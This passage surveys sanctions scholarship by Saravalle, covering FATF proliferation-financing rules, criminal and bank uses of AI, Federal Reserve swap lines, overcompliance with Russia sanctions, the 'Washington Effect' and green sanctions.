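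FATF ended the exemption two years later, in October 2020, when it required countries and private firms to assess and reduce the risk that someone would breach or evade the sanctions against proliferation financing (FATF 2020). It planned to start judging countries on the new duty in its next round of evaluations, according to Mondaq's *FATF Plenary Outcomes* (2020). The duty covers only those sanctions, so it is narrower than a duty to look for every kind of weapons funding.

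The passage barely covers how criminals might use AI themselves. The authors mention hostile use once, noting that opponents could manipulate markets or destabilise currencies. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped send American share prices down and up again within minutes. But they set the subject aside because they considered such an attack closer to a cyberattack than to economic statecraft. Elsewhere in the report, they discuss at length how opponents could use AI or fool it.

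By 2025 FATF was treating criminal use of AI as a major concern. In one case it describes, criminals used deepfakes (realistic forgeries of people's faces and voices) to impersonate a firm's senior executives in a video conference and persuaded its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. The 2018 report had made a good forecast in predicting that forged audio and video would fool untrained people within about five years.

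FATF also describes methods criminals could use next, some based on real cases. They could train a model on ordinary wages and trade payments so that their own transfers look normal, or have AI agents send small sums through hundreds of accounts. They could also use AI to study the warning signs that regulators publish and avoid them. A bank that trains its system on past crimes would face criminals whose AI learns from its defences. FATF's suggested protections include continuous red-teaming, which goes further than the testing before use recommended in the 2018 report.

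Banks are using AI in response. FATF reports that one bank asked a company with suspicious transactions for photographs of its premises. The bank's software detected that the background closely resembled a forged document from an earlier high-risk customer. The 2018 report proposed a similar use of image recognition, but with pictures found by searching the customer's social media rather than requested by the bank.

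States under sanctions can use the same tools. Arnold (2026), in *Algorithms of evasion*, a paper for the London security think tank RUSI, warns that North Korea and Iran could use AI to mass-produce fraudulent documents and launder cryptocurrency more efficiently. He thinks this could overwhelm banks that still rely on manual checks and fixed rules. Among other steps, he wants national authorities to consider "safe harbour" provisions that would give banks some legal protection when they use AI models to look for proliferation financing.

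## After CNAS: the Federal Reserve, Russia and sanctions as regulation

After CNAS, Saravalle held a fellowship on the Senate Banking Committee and then earned two degrees at Columbia University. In those years he stopped warning that sanctions would drive other countries away from the dollar and began to treat sanctions as a way for the United States to regulate banks around the world.

Saravalle was a fellow on the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, probably between the second half of 2018 and the summer of 2019. His Just Security biography lists the fellowship and his research post at CNAS without dates. His CNAS biography does not mention the fellowship, and he had left the committee by August 2019, when he proposed "green sanctions" against climate change in the *Financial Times*. The introduction to that article, reprinted in *What if the world applied "green sanctions"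 to Australia?* (Llewellyn-Smith, 2019), says that he "previously worked" at the committee.

In 2022 he received a law degree from Columbia Law School and a master's in public administration from the university's School of International and Public Affairs. *Recasting Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering* is his 70-page student article, or "note", in the *Columbia Business Law Review*. In it he applies a theory by Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, and thanks her for her guidance.

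None of his known biographies lists a job after Columbia. The one printed with *Bargaining Chip?* (2022) describes him only as someone who writes about sanctions and economic statecraft.

### Swap lines and the warning he took back

In 2018 Saravalle and Rosenberg warned that aggressive sanctions might wear down American financial power. Saravalle withdrew the warning in CNAS's *How U.S. Sanctions Depend on the Federal Reserve* (2020), where he counted himself among the commentators who had feared "sanctions overreach" while the dollar showed little sign of decline.

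He thought they had overlooked the Federal Reserve. Banks and companies outside the United States owe huge sums in dollars, and in a panic they may find nobody willing to lend them more. An American bank in this position can get an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve, which can create as many dollars as it needs. Other central banks can create only their own currencies, and their stocks of dollars may run out. A swap line lets them exchange their own currencies for dollars from the Federal Reserve.

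Suppose a German bank has to repay $100 million and owns sound loans that it cannot sell quickly:

1. The European Central Bank gives the Federal Reserve $100 million worth of euros and receives dollars.
2. It lends the dollars to the German bank, which puts up its loans as security.
3. The German bank repays its creditor without having to sell the loans at a bad price.
4. Later, the German bank repays the European Central Bank. The two central banks then reverse the swap at the original exchange rate, and the European Central Bank pays interest.

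The Federal Reserve takes little risk, because the European Central Bank owes it the dollars even if the German bank fails.

The Federal Reserve relied on swap lines in the 2008 financial crisis and afterwards made its lines with the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland permanent. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, it revived temporary lines with nine more countries, including Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. At the end of May, almost $450 billion was outstanding. China and Russia had no swap lines with the Fed. They could use a new facility that let nearly any central bank temporarily exchange US Treasury securities for dollars, but only up to the amount of securities it already owned.

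Saravalle concluded that sanctions had only a marginal effect on the dollar compared with this support. Foreign governments were asking the Federal Reserve for help, not looking for alternatives to the dollar each time OFAC issued a new rule. People who wanted to use sanctions against corruption or climate change therefore did not need to worry about the dollar. He added that opponents of sanctions should judge each policy by its results. In his view, "maximum pressure" on Iran had left the dollar dominant, but it had failed to coerce Iran and had done major humanitarian damage.

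The demand for swap lines is good evidence that much of the world could not do without dollars in 2020, but it is weaker evidence about the future. A bank that already owes dollars must get them, whatever it thinks of American foreign policy, but it can choose another currency for its next loan. The countries with the most reason to leave the dollar also had the least to lose, since they had no swap lines. Their governments might see the Federal Reserve's freedom to choose whom it rescues as another reason to leave. David Adler and Andres Arauz, two critics whom Saravalle quotes, called that choice "monetary triage". So far, the shift to the yuan has been consistent with Saravalle's view, since it has stayed mostly within heavily sanctioned countries.

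### Overcompliance with the Russia sanctions

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to much larger sanctions than those Saravalle had studied at CNAS. Within a week the United States had cut off some of Russia's biggest banks from the dollar system and, with its allies, sanctioned the Russian central bank. Saravalle described their effects in *Bargaining Chip?* (2022), published in Phenomenal World on March 9.

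He thought that overcompliance was the main reason the sanctions hurt so quickly. OFAC had said on its website that companies could still pay for Russian oil and gas through sanctioned banks. Many traders stayed away anyway. They feared fines and new sanctions, and had seen the public anger at Shell after it legally bought a cheap Russian cargo. The Monetary Authority of Singapore merely reminded its banks to manage their risks, and Saravalle suggested that a cautious bank would respond by dropping Russian business altogether.

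Russian airlines suffered from several kinds of pressure at once. Aeroflot lost access to Sabre, a flight booking system. European firms had to cancel their leases on more than half of Russia's aircraft, and the Russian government stopped its airlines from flying abroad for fear that the owners would seize the planes. Export controls cut off spare parts. The English football club Manchester United ended its sponsorship deal with Aeroflot, though no sanction required it to.

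Overcompliance becomes a problem when the United States wants to lift sanctions. American officials can promise Russia that companies will be free to return, but they cannot make BP buy back its stake of almost 20 percent in the oil company Rosneft. After the 2015 nuclear deal, John Kerry, then Secretary of State, travelled to Europe to encourage banks to resume business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had run the Treasury's sanctions campaign against Iran, publicly refused. American banks still could not deal with Iran, and Levey saw no sense in risking a future penalty. If a target expects companies to stay away even after sanctions end, an offer to lift them is worth less to it.

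Saravalle called the cumulative effect on Russia "catastrophic" and cited a J.P. Morgan forecast that its economy would shrink by 7 percent in 2022. Russia's statistics office first put the actual fall at 2.1 percent and later revised it down, and the economy grew in each of the next two years. Energy was the main weakness in the sanctions. Europe kept buying Russian oil for most of 2022, when prices were high, and buyers in India and China took much of the oil that Western traders avoided. The Russian central bank also stopped the early panic by raising interest rates to 20 percent and limiting how much money could leave the country.

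These events suggest a limit to overcompliance that Saravalle did not stress. A London bank or an American software company has a lot to lose in the West and little to gain in Russia, but an Indian refinery offered a large discount on oil may decide differently, particularly if its government approves. However, GDP makes the sanctions look weaker than they were, because it includes weapons production, which rose sharply during the war, and does not show how much harder it became for Russia to buy advanced parts.

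Saravalle was more cautious about what the damage would achieve, and that caution has held up better than his forecast of the damage itself. Iran and Venezuela had shown that "there is no set amount of pain that leads to concessions", and that a sanctioned economy can keep running at a lower level.

### Two models of sanctions

In March 2022, Saravalle still described the Russia sanctions as a bargaining chip. In his law review note, he argues that this is only one way to think about sanctions, and often not the best one.

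Under what he calls the bargaining model, a government uses sanctions to cause economic pain, the target changes its behaviour, and the government lifts the sanctions. Researchers who judge sanctions this way have reported success rates of 5, 34 and 41 percent, the last in a 2016 CNAS report led by Rosenberg. Critics dispute the studies' definitions of success and the time they allow for sanctions to work.

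Saravalle objects that many targets cannot make a deal. The United States can negotiate a ceasefire with Russia, but no foreign minister can sign an agreement on behalf of the world's hackers, and there is no date on which cybercrime will end. For threats like these he proposes a regulatory model, in which the restriction is itself the goal. Permanently shutting people who spread nuclear weapons technology out of correspondent banking is, in his view, financial regulation, similar to a rule that keeps money away from banks with too little capital. By contrast, the United States is bargaining when it sanctions a country's coal producers to make that country give up a nuclear weapons programme.

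The two approaches clashed over Banco Delta Asia, the Macao bank that the Treasury had labelled a money laundering concern. Once North Korea began to negotiate, State Department officials were willing to undo the restrictions to get a nuclear agreement. Treasury officials replied that the bank had not fixed the problems behind the label. If a diplomatic deal could remove the label, banks would have less reason to take future ones seriously.

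Saravalle was still adding sources to the note in late April 2022, so he had not changed his mind between the two pieces. The pieces are compatible in principle. Russia has a government that can make concessions, and in the note he also describes the 2022 sanctions as an attempt to make Moscow back down. He quotes Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, saying that month that the sanctions were not meant to last indefinitely.

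The two kinds of sanctions conflict because the same banks carry out both. The United States benefits from banks doing more than the law requires when it wants to exclude corrupt money for good, but it needs those banks to return when it wants to trade sanctions for a ceasefire. Banks that have learned to treat sanctions as permanent will be slow to return. Saravalle describes both effects, but neither piece offers a way to get the extra compliance without the reluctance to return.

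### Bradford's five conditions

If sanctions are a form of regulation, they can be compared with other rules that work beyond a country's borders, such as those Bradford studied in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. She found that companies around the world often follow European Union standards on privacy, chemicals or food even where they do not have to, because it is easier than making different products for different markets. This requires five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict standards, targets that cannot move away, and products or businesses that companies cannot easily divide between markets. Bradford thought that American financial rules would usually not spread this way because money can move. Saravalle argues that sanctions and AML/CFT rules meet all five conditions, and calls the result the "Washington Effect".

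A large market gives companies a reason to follow its rules. African farmers follow European food safety rules because Europe is their most important export market. The French energy company Total left an Iranian gas project in 2018 for a similar reason, since American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing and Americans owned more than 30 percent of its shares.

A large market is of little use to a government that cannot write and enforce rules for it. Saravalle thinks the United States has far more regulatory capacity in sanctions than the EU, where all member states must agree to sanctions and each then enforces them separately. American courts have usually deferred to the Treasury, and prosecutors have extended the Treasury's reach through settlements in which a bank avoids trial by accepting years of outside monitoring.

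Strict standards matter because a company that wants one policy worldwide will choose the one that satisfies its strictest regulator. American sanctions are generally the strictest and carry the largest fines. Saravalle argues that national security is an exception to Bradford's claim that the United States is often too friendly to business to regulate strictly. Unlike many other American regulators, OFAC does not have to show that the benefits of its rules exceed their costs.

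Non-divisibility means a company cannot follow the strict rules in one place and looser ones elsewhere. Sometimes the law prevents it. HSBC accepted a monitor as part of a 2012 settlement over sanctions and money laundering, and later gave the American government information about the Chinese company Huawei's dealings with Iran. When Beijing complained, the bank replied that the monitor had left it no choice. In other cases, a bank applies the American rules to everything because it cannot tell which payments are linked to the United States, or because two sets of checks would cost too much.

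Saravalle disagrees with Bradford about inelastic targets, meaning people or firms that cannot escape a rule by moving. She points out that some companies left American stock exchanges after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed stricter accounting rules. He answers that money moves through channels that cannot themselves be moved. If Congress had made those rules a condition of using American correspondent banks, a company could not have escaped them by listing its shares in London.

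His best evidence is Wegelin, a Swiss bank that held at least $1.2 billion in undeclared accounts for tax evaders. American prosecutors targeted the account it used to handle dollars at a bank in Stamford, Connecticut. Wegelin could no longer process dollar payments and eventually closed. The case had nothing to do with national security, which helps Saravalle's argument that the method could work for other kinds of financial regulation. But it was one prosecution, not a lasting set of rules. Companies can also avoid the dollar, as Total did when it raised money from Chinese lenders for a gas project in Russia. Saravalle thinks the United States could close such gaps with broader sanctions.

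He also admits that the Washington Effect involves more open coercion than Bradford's version. European officials can usually leave companies to adapt in their own interest, while American officials threaten to cut a bank off from dollars. Saravalle sees this as a difference of degree, since a bank that obeys to keep its dollar account is also acting in its own interest.

### Threats from courts and Congress

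Saravalle thinks threats inside the United States could matter more than a loss of dollar dominance, because they would weaken the country's capacity to regulate or make its rules less strict.

American courts had already begun to defer less. In 2019 a judge threw out an OFAC fine against Exxon Mobil, one of the few companies to challenge such a penalty. In 2020 judges blocked President Trump's attempts to use emergency powers against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. Members of Congress proposed limiting those powers, with one bill restricting their initial use to 60 days. Saravalle also expected businesses to resist more if the government used sanctions for purposes further from national security, such as climate policy. Business groups might then demand the cost-benefit tests that OFAC has so far avoided.

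Later events partly support his view. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning software used by Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. In March 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on the service. It also exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners, part of a reform Saravalle had thought might strengthen American regulation. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers act of 1977 does not allow a president to impose tariffs, although the president can still use it to block property. These setbacks are narrow, and OFAC's sanctions list has kept growing.

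Saravalle's ranking makes most sense as a judgement about how likely each threat is. If the world did stop using dollars, the United States would lose both much of its market power and its hold over foreign banks, which would do more damage than any court ruling on OFAC's procedures.

### Accountability and the dispute over green sanctions

Saravalle raises several objections to his own proposal. Foreign countries have little say in rules the United States makes alone. Even the usual protections of American law may not help, because banks often obey a proposed rule before the public can comment on it. A blacklisted bank may lose its business partners without a formal order it could challenge in court. Lasting sanctions may also raise a constitutional problem. In a 2002 case over a charity's frozen assets, an American court said that a temporary freeze was not a government seizure of property,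 but that a very long freeze might be.

Success is also harder to define under the regulatory model. If the goal is compliance, any sanction that banks follow will seem to work. A fairer test is whether the harmful activity decreases. The AML/CFT rules do badly on this test, judging by the tiny share of criminal money that authorities seize. Sanctions on states do better, given Peez's finding that they are more successful at limiting a target than at persuading it.

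In November 2019, the historian Nicholas Mulder answered Saravalle by name in *Can 'Climate Sanctions' Save the Planet?*, an article in The Nation. Saravalle had argued that negotiating climate agreements was slow and sometimes unnecessary. Mulder replied that American sanctions usually fail to change other states' behavior, encourage nationalism, and do lasting harm, mostly to the poorest. In a later article, he added that climate sanctions would make it harder to cooperate with China.

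The regulatory model Saravalle set out three years later addresses part of this criticism. A rule that cuts illegal loggers off from banks does not have to change any government's mind or punish a whole country. But the model does not address the point about China, because no bank rule can replace China's cooperation. Saravalle cites Mulder's articles in the note and accepts that the United States may alienate partners it needs by acting alone.

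The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, described green sanctions as still uncommon. It gave the example of Try Pheap, a Cambodian businessman involved in illegal logging, whom the United States sanctioned in 2019. Members of Congress introduced a bill that year to sanction foreigners who make climate change worse, and had to reintroduce it in 2021 and 2024.
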